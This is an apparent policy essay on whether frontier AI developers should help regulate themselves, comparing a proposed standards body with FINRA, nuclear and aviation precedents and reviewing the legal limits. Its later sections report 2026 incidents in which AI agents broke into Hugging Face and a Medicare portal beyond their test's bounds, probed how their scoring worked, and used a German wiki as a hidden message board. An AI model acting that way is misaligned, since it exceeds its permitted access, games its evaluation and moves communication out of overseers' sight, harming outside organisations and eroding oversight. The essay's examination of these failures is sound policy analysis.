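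Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The law also gives them a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute, currently up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns.

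Peer pressure had limits even there. INPO repeatedly warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant, and the company did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the president and chairman soon left. INPO had seen the problem earlier, but the company acted only after the NRC used its power to stop the plant. In 2002 both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

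Reactors have become far more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and more than 90 percent in recent years, and emergency shutdowns became rare. But the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and in the 1990s many plants began selling power in competitive markets, where every idle day cost them money. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every American operator joined, leaving none for comparison.

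The nuclear operators of 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so one could show another its mistakes without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a developer may gain when a rival has an accident. When Fable 5 went offline, its customers had to find another supplier. A shared duty to pay for each other's disasters could give developers the common interest that nuclear operators had, but it would require a law, and developers would have to agree on which disasters counted.

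### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

Delegation can also fail when a regulator has every legal power it needs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. By November 2016, the FAA had given Boeing responsibility for 79 of the 91 certification plans for its new 737 MAX aircraft.

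The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. According to a House committee's 2020 investigation, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

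In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees with delegated FAA powers said they had experienced undue pressure. Legally, they acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA was also slow to act. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying until after the second crash.

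A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the employees who receive these powers, and penalises managers who interfere with them. Thomas suggests that an AI body borrow staff from its members to write audit rules, and similar protections would matter there. Developers would also need to tell their supervisor about changes they make to a model after it is tested, since they can alter a model faster than Boeing could alter an aircraft.

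### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an AI standards body in the United States. The body would be a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and pay for large amounts of computing power.

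The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. With help from federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger was serious enough.

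Accounts of the plan differ on two details. TechCentral describes a "majority-independent board", but in his essay Hassabis promises only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. A board with three independents out of fifteen would meet that description. Fortune (2026) gives the review period as "at least" 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, which would let a developer hand over its model a week before launch.

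The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day or so. Dario Amodei still preferred the aviation-style agency he had proposed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### The Treasury's plan and the developers' own body

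The administration was considering a similar arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. By 20 July the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal could not establish how the regulator would be funded, what it would test, or what the SEC would do.

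The SEC was an odd choice, since its expertise is in financial markets and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. The SEC can make brokers join FINRA because a statute requires membership, but no statute lets it make AI developers join a similar body. An executive order could therefore at most have set up a voluntary one.

The White House had drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of a report by The Information on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

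OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

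The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, partly because CAISI already does. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to add their own tests. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

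As of early December 2026, there was still no sign that the body had opened. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August to become chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The federal government's next move probably depends on the Super Intelligence Force, whose 120 days run out at the start of February. Its head, Jay Clayton, supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said the public wanted to know that the government was policing AI and called incident reporting a central priority. Hindustan Times lists Rice as an outside participant in the task force, so she might link the two efforts.

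| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Treasury plan | Developers' planned body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of release in the US | Not known | Undecided, with no law to compel it |
| Funding | Industry fees | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal, agency not named | SEC | None |
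| Who approves the rules | SEC, after public comment on major changes | Not specified | Not known | The body itself, presumably |
| Checks | Examinations, with a right to records and testimony | Tests of each frontier model before release | Not known | Outside tests and accredited auditors |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No release in the US, once tests are compulsory | Not known | Not announced |
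| Appeal outside the body | SEC, then federal court | Not specified | Not known | None announced |

Based on the published details, the developers' body resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than FINRA. It could still become stricter than Responsible Care, because its auditors might check the kind of information that Responsible Care members only self-reported. But an auditor's finding has little force unless the body can punish the developer or a government can step in.

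### A regulator with a dozen members

FINRA can expel a small brokerage without disturbing the market, and its other members hardly notice the lost fees. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Expelling one from a compulsory scheme could cut off millions of users, so the threat might be no more credible than a threat to take a television station off the air.

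Voluntary membership also makes funding insecure. Suppose an AI body costs $300 million a year and six developers each pay $50 million. If one leaves in protest at a test result, the other five must each pay $60 million, or the body must cut a sixth of its work. A compulsory levy removes this threat, because a developer could not stop paying without leaving the business.

Thomas replies that a small membership is easier to watch. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud, could hide among thousands of brokers, but a dozen AI developers could not escape notice so easily. This is true of their public conduct, but less so of models they use only internally. To limit the members' power, Thomas wants independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene. He would also give each member a board seat. With twelve members, independent directors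 would need at least 13 seats for a majority, making a board of at least 25.

Reserving board seats for the public may not be enough to keep a self-regulator independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that public representatives can acquire conflicts of interest over time, even where they outnumber industry representatives. It proposes dividing funding by task, so that industry could pay for shared testing equipment but only neutral funders would pay for the work of defining "safe." This would address the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed in auditing, though it leaves open who the neutral funders would be.

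### Rules for an unsettled science

Much of FINRA's rulebook applies principles that people already accept, such as the principle that a broker may not spend a client's money. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on what makes a model safe enough. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models soon score so high on benchmarks that the results are no longer informative, and that testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are.

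Hassabis would update the tests about every three months and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. FINRA's usual procedure may be too slow for this. If a supervisor took the full 240 days to approve a new test, the test would have been due for replacement twice before it was approved. Thomas would let minor changes to tests take effect at once, as minor FINRA rules do. But a change that decides whether a company can sell its main product is not minor, and the company would have good reason to demand a hearing first.

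A new body could avoid much of the difficulty by starting with tasks that need less scientific agreement. Developers can report break-ins in a common format without agreeing on how much biological knowledge is dangerous. The three companies' plan already covers incident reports and auditors' qualifications, so their body could begin with those.

Secrecy is another problem that FINRA never had to solve. A body that tested every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be useful to attackers. It would have to withhold those findings, which would make it harder for the public to tell whether the body was doing its job.

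### Doing without a supervisor

Critics doubt that a purely private body can restrain its founders. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that international standards for banking and money laundering worked because ignoring them brought real penalties. The record of Responsible Care supports his argument, as does that of INPO, since Philadelphia Electric changed only after the NRC closed its plant.

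An article in City Journal defends self-regulation on the ground that nobody in government knows enough to write the rules. It cites the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that companies regulate themselves partly to avoid government regulation. Companies do have this incentive, but it disappears if politicians promise not to legislate. It may also weaken once a law is certain, as platforms' scores under the EU hate-speech code may have fallen at that point. FINRA, the article's favourite example of self-regulation, is supervised by the government.

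Speed is a better argument for starting with a private body. Three companies can agree on a reporting format in months, while Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and a later statute could adopt whatever had worked. However, politicians might treat the private body as proof that no statute is necessary. The White House accord does not replace a statute because, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it names no federal agency to supervise compliance.

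Government supervision also creates risks. TechCentral raises the concern that the Trump administration could use the body against companies it disliked, and notes that the government would keep its export-control powers anyway. Other countries may also be reluctant to let an American body decide which models reach them. The National reports that Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to build its own coalition on AI regulation. Independent directors and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the risk of political misuse at home, but would not give foreign governments a say in the body's decisions.

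### Small and open developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for rules but objected to who was writing them. The three founders expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, according to 李. Those companies could therefore have little influence on standards that later apply to them.

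Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would not keep many rivals out. This argument is stronger for Thomas's own scheme, which would define members by size and spending, than for Hassabis's, which would define them by test scores. Under Hassabis's scheme, a small company could adapt a free open-weight model until the model scored above the threshold, and then face the same review as Google with a fraction of the staff.

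Open-weight developers would struggle to comply with a rule that requires them to fix flaws after release, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Supporters of strict rules would call this a good reason to test such models more carefully before release. But a standard could also demand safeguards that work only on a company's own servers, and closed developers would have a commercial reason to vote for it. Open-weight developers would need a vote on such standards in the self-regulatory body, and a government supervisor able to strike them down.

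### Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

American antitrust law bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement on how to test models would normally fall into the second group, and engineers from rival companies routinely agree on technical standards. An agreement to delay releases or slow down training is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

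Good intentions do not excuse an agreement that breaks antitrust law. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous to the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a remedy, AI companies would be agreeing to hold back a danger, but they would still need to show that their agreement did not unreasonably harm competition.

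A standards body can also break the law by shutting out a rival. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electric cables, paid for about 230 people to join a private standards association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel maker Allied Tube was not immune from an antitrust suit over the vote. An open-weight developer could bring a similar suit if closed developers packed a committee to vote against it.

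A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies face if they notify the government and follow an open, balanced process, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Developers can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue, but a favourable answer would not stop a state or a competitor from suing.

Thomas sees a supervised body created by statute as the solution, because courts generally let securities law override antitrust law where the two clearly conflict and the SEC supervises the conduct. This protection does not cover private side deals, and the Justice Department sued the Nasdaq dealers over their price quotes. The developers' planned body would have no such protection. It could probably write tests and reporting formats safely, but its legal position would be weak if it coordinated the slowdown Hassabis described.

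### Limits on delegating power to a private body

A compulsory body would face a different legal problem, because the Constitution does not let Congress give private parties the final say over other people's rights. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours for smaller rivals. Four years later it upheld a new coal law that let private boards propose prices but left the decision to a federal commission. A private body may therefore help govern an industry if a public agency remains in control.

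*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested how much control the SEC needs over FINRA. A FINRA panel ruled in 2022 that Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, had taken unauthorised fees from its customers, and ordered its expulsion. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and began a faster case that could have expelled it at once. Alpine could have asked the SEC to review an expulsion, but it might have gone out of business before the review.

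In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not impose such a penalty alone. The court let FINRA continue hearing the case and did not rule on fines or shorter suspensions. One judge would have halted the whole proceeding. The ruling was preliminary and did not finally decide whether FINRA's structure is lawful. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case in June 2025.

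Congress had to repair a similar scheme for horse racing. In 2020 it gave a private authority the power to write national rules on doping and safety, but the supervising agency, the FTC, could only approve or reject them. An appeals court struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules itself. Congress gave the FTC that power within six weeks. Courts then disagreed about whether the FTC also had enough control over enforcement, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider the question.

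An AI statute could avoid these problems by letting a federal agency rewrite the body's rules and review its penalties before they take effect. In Hassabis's later stage, a model that failed a test would be kept off the American market. *Alpine* does not settle whether a private body could block a model without agency review, since a company may survive the loss of one model. But a delay of several months could make the model nearly worthless, so a cautious Congress would require an agency to confirm the decision. The agency would have to act within days for its review to be of much use. FINRA's ordinary procedure is far slower, and Alpine was still in business more than two years after the panel first ordered its expulsion.

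## Whether frontier developers should be treated as co-regulators

Congress could let frontier developers help regulate AI as long as a public agency kept control. Whether Congress should do so depends on the role it gives them. A developer might draft rules for the whole industry, follow its own rules under threat of penalties, or hold power over its rivals. Its expertise is a good qualification for drafting rules but a weaker one for judging competitors.

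Supporters say that developers understand their models better than officials do, can act before a law exists, see misuse first and can switch the systems off. Opponents say that the companies have a conflict of interest, face competitive pressure and have no mandate from voters. They also fear that a private scheme would take the place of a law. The developers' conduct in 2026 tests several of these claims.

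### Drafting the rules

Developers can tell officials which records a laboratory keeps, where an auditor should look and which tests no longer work. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given some members of Congress a draft bill. This shows what a developer can contribute and why its drafts need checking.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a Bill that would require developers to test their frontier models, disclose the findings and let evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine the models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

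Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks a company must plan for, which is a much earlier stage than government intervention. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that fraud committed with AI would not count.

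Specialists disagreed about the draft. The blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, by making auditors work continuously and giving them better access to information, but it was much weaker on an agency's power to write further rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who together with Dean Ball had argued for regulating companies instead of models, called the draft "astonishingly bad".

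The draft was therefore strongest on auditing, where Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, and weakest on the powers that would most constrain the company. Self-interest or Anthropic's experience with the June export controls could explain this. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still limit such powers if they did not trust the executive branch.

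The clause on state laws is harder to defend. It would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He called the draft a text for discussion and promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in areas like standards for evaluators. The blogger was not satisfied, because the federal standard on offer was not strong.

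Industries often ask for regulation in a form that suits them. In the Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Michael Hiltzik recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress in 2022 to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That agency was short of money and overworked, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency.

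A developer's draft can still be useful. Bullock identified good clauses as well as bad ones, and a public agency could have kept the good ones. But he and the other critics could assess the draft only because someone leaked it. A developer that helps write the rules should have to publish its proposals, and someone outside the industry should be able to reject them, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner rejected two industry codes.

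### Keeping their own rules

A developer can read an agent's logs while it works and stop a training run within minutes. No inspector can do either without the company's help, so any workable system will leave much of the daily checking to developers.

*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion article by an adviser to the nuclear operators' institute, separates two purposes of regulation. The first is to learn about new risks and teach firms to avoid them, and the second is to set binding rules and punish those who break them. The institute concentrated on the first. The article argues that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. It also concedes that the US government may no longer be able to credibly threaten stricter rules.

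Without such a threat, financial pressure discourages restraint. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. Pausing would be very expensive for a company with those commitments, even if its own safety staff recommended it. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects on democratic grounds that companies that profit from AI should not alone decide how much risk society accepts.

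### What developers disclosed in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an attacker using autonomous AI had broken into its systems. It also reported the attack to the police, according to MyJoyOnline. The rest of this account comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, which had been taking a cybersecurity test inside the company. It announced this the next day.

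Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* reports that the company found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

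OpenAI was less forthcoming about a German programming wiki that its agents had used as a message board for roughly two months. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) cites unnamed employees who say that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said publicly that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), accepted the need for more openness. Within days, outside researchers had traced its agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

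The Australian case is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs.

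| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | How the outside world learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | About two months, around May and June | Disputed; staff said weeks before the news report | Reuters report, 4 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's email to the agency, 10 September |
| Hugging Face | Mainly 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July |
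| Anthropic's four cases | During earlier tests | After OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | Anthropic's own announcement |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling people, but had learned to tell them sooner, even with partial information. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for others. It had also paused some training without an order from any regulator. These actions suggest that OpenAI does not care only about speed.

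### Relying on companies for information

These cases weaken the claim that developers are the first to detect problems. OpenAI had the logs, but Hugging Face discovered the attack. *Who Can Say No?* cites a UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a review in July.

Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about what they do find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million in lost business, and that hiding one costs $80 million if it comes out. The developer should report if the chance of exposure is at least 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percent. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The Australian agency had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's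 email. If the chance of exposure were only 10 percent, a law would need a penalty for hiding incidents, *F*, large enough that

**0.1 × ($80 million + F) ≥ $20 million**

which means at least $120 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

OpenAI told Australia, which counts in its favour, but it sent the email less than a week after the Reuters report on the wiki, when it had new reason to expect exposure. The timing can't show whether the report prompted the email.

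American law did not require disclosure. A California official told state legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after that attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. The European Commission, which has a legal right to reports of serious incidents, received one about the wiki but would not say when, so the report may have arrived only after the press coverage. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening.

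OpenAI published its own reporting rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety teams decide whether to disclose it. The targets are six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a little more work, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the framework sets no time limit for the kind of incident outsiders most need to hear about.

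A legal deadline for reporting would help only partly. About 84 days passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, and OpenAI did not record the incident for the first 55. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by about 26 days, less than a third of the delay. Better monitoring would have to remove the rest. The government also needs to be ready for such reports, since the agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it.

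Outside investigators can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, to examine the Hugging Face attack, and they produced a 91-page report from about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, not to steal the test's answers, as was commonly believed. METR praised OpenAI for setting an "excellent precedent".

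But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The review covered about a week according to Fortune, or 18 days according to Mission Local, and on either account it left out May, when the first signs appeared. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a developer's goodwill for access and must weigh how hard to press. The investigators' report is good evidence of what the agents did that July but shows little about how the company performed, and a regulator judging whether a developer keeps its own rules would need to know both.

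### Power over other developers

A careful developer cannot restrain a careless one by helping to draft rules or by policing itself. A body with legal powers over all developers could, and Lawfare uses this argument to support a federally supervised self-regulator. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* adds that the companies, like the nuclear operators, have a shared interest in watching one another. The Australian hearing suggests this interest has limits. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days, or sooner", which The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) interpreted as a dig at its rival OpenAI.

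Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, opposes handing regulation to the companies. She argues that product liability, negligence, consumer-protection and criminal law already apply to them, and she wants prosecutors to hold executives responsible for the break-ins. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest firms. She cites Meta as a warning about private schemes, because its efforts to govern itself from about 2018 seemed to her designed to hold off government scrutiny.

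Khan is right that developers are already subject to the law, but existing law may not fit these cases well. The main American hacking statute punishes intentional access, and OpenAI says it intended none. A negligence claim requires a victim who has suffered a loss, and the owners of a little-used wiki may not have suffered one. Khan also describes Dario Amodei as asking for companies to police themselves, but omits that Amodei proposed an agency in June with the power to block models.

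Tom Wheeler would allow industry a role under supervision. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, published by Brookings, Wheeler and Levin (2024) proposed a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards firms for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. They warned that without enforceable common standards, some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) again argued that laboratories need to make decisions in the public interest.

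In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency. Khan starts from existing law, but they see reliance on laws written for other industries as a debt that grows with each new technology. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition, and protect personal data. They accept self-regulation only as an addition to law, because FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed as well as its own rules. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation and doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. The drawback is that a new agency would need time to hire experts and write rules.

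In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball still wants private organisations to do the checking. He opposes a licensing agency because AI's risks are too varied for one body to handle, and because both the industry and its enemies would put political pressure on the agency. He would add national transparency rules and government testing for security risks, and he names METR as an early example of a private verifier. The Hugging Face investigation shows what such verifiers could find. It also shows that they need a legal right of access to choose for themselves what to examine.

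The Cato Institute worries more about the government. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force, has said that officials would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could punish a company for its models' answers about politics if there are no written criteria or right of appeal, both of which were missing in June. That is a good argument for binding officials to written rules, but not for letting developers judge one another instead. Of the three roles, these writers give the least support to power over rivals, and the companies' record of reporting their own failures does not strengthen the case for it.

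### Where the comparison with cyberspace holds

Governments can find AI developers much more easily than hackers. There are few frontier developers, and they have offices, staff and bank accounts. Australia questioned a senior OpenAI executive in public within two weeks of announcing the breaches. By contrast, no officer of Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group, has stood trial in the United States. But Sam Altman declined to appear, and Australia's main leverage over an American company is access to the Australian market.

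Tracing AI agents to their developer was harder than the small number of developers suggests. In July, Hugging Face knew for five days that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, until OpenAI identified them from its own systems. On the German wiki, about half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, a clue that other agents might not leave. The security companies that trace state hackers usually work for the victims, whereas the company that holds the evidence about AI agents may be the one at fault.

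Norms may be forming in a similar way in both fields. OpenAI said in September that no common standard existed for disclosing incidents. A month later Kwon apologised for being slow instead of claiming a right to stay silent. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state's excuses helped to confirm a rule. By the same reasoning, Kwon's apology is some evidence that companies now accept a duty to warn. But apologising is easy for companies, as it is for states, so how companies respond to the next incident will be better evidence.

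Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which officials can find and count, whereas hackers need little more than a laptop and some rented servers. This helps governments oversee the training of new models more than it helps them control existing ones. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, points out that the knowledge behind AI is public, that anyone can buy computing power, and that no single country can decide which capabilities exist. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told Mission Local that the "genie is out of the bottle" because people can already download and alter countless open models. Once a model's weights are public, controlling misuse becomes much more like fighting ransomware, with many unknown users in many countries.

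The possibility of irreversible harm is where the comparison fails most seriously. Power companies restored electricity in Ukraine within hours, and governments could spend years learning how to respond to such attacks. Penalties after the event assume that the offender can pay and that payment repairs the damage. Limited liability weakens both assumptions, as the Common Dreams article argues, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If *q* is the chance of a disaster, *D* the damage and *V* the value of the company, the company's own expected loss is at most

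**q × min(D, V)**

If a company worth $2 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $2 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. A $5 billion precaution that removes the risk would be worth it for the public but not for the shareholders. These numbers are invented, though press reports put Anthropic's planned valuation near $2 trillion. Even perfect enforcement of the existing law that Khan relies on would not close the gap between public and private losses, which supports her call for compulsory testing as well.

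If an AI system could cause irreversible harm, someone must be able to stop it beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* observes that developers build the systems and decide when to use them, while independent evaluators can examine them and give warnings but cannot stop anything. The power to stop a dangerous model is useful only if someone can exercise it in time, whereas sanctions on an attacker can be useful even if they work slowly.

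### Conditions accepted and disputed

Compulsory incident reporting has unusually wide support. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, wants American transparency laws to cover incidents like those of 2026. Ball, Khan, Ramzanali and Lenhart, and Anthropic also include outside testing or auditing in their plans, and most of them want Congress to back these duties with some public authority. Cato and the companies' critics agree, for different reasons, that published rules are better than private negotiations between officials and developers.

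This agreement is not universal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a national AI regulator, and City Journal prefers self-regulation. Neither has explained what would make a company report a breach that nobody else had noticed.

The evaluators' independence remains in dispute. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and California's new law has a similar rule. Ramos asks who would select the evaluators. Krueger wants investigators to come from organisations that are not cultivating a relationship with the company, and to have as much time and access as they need.

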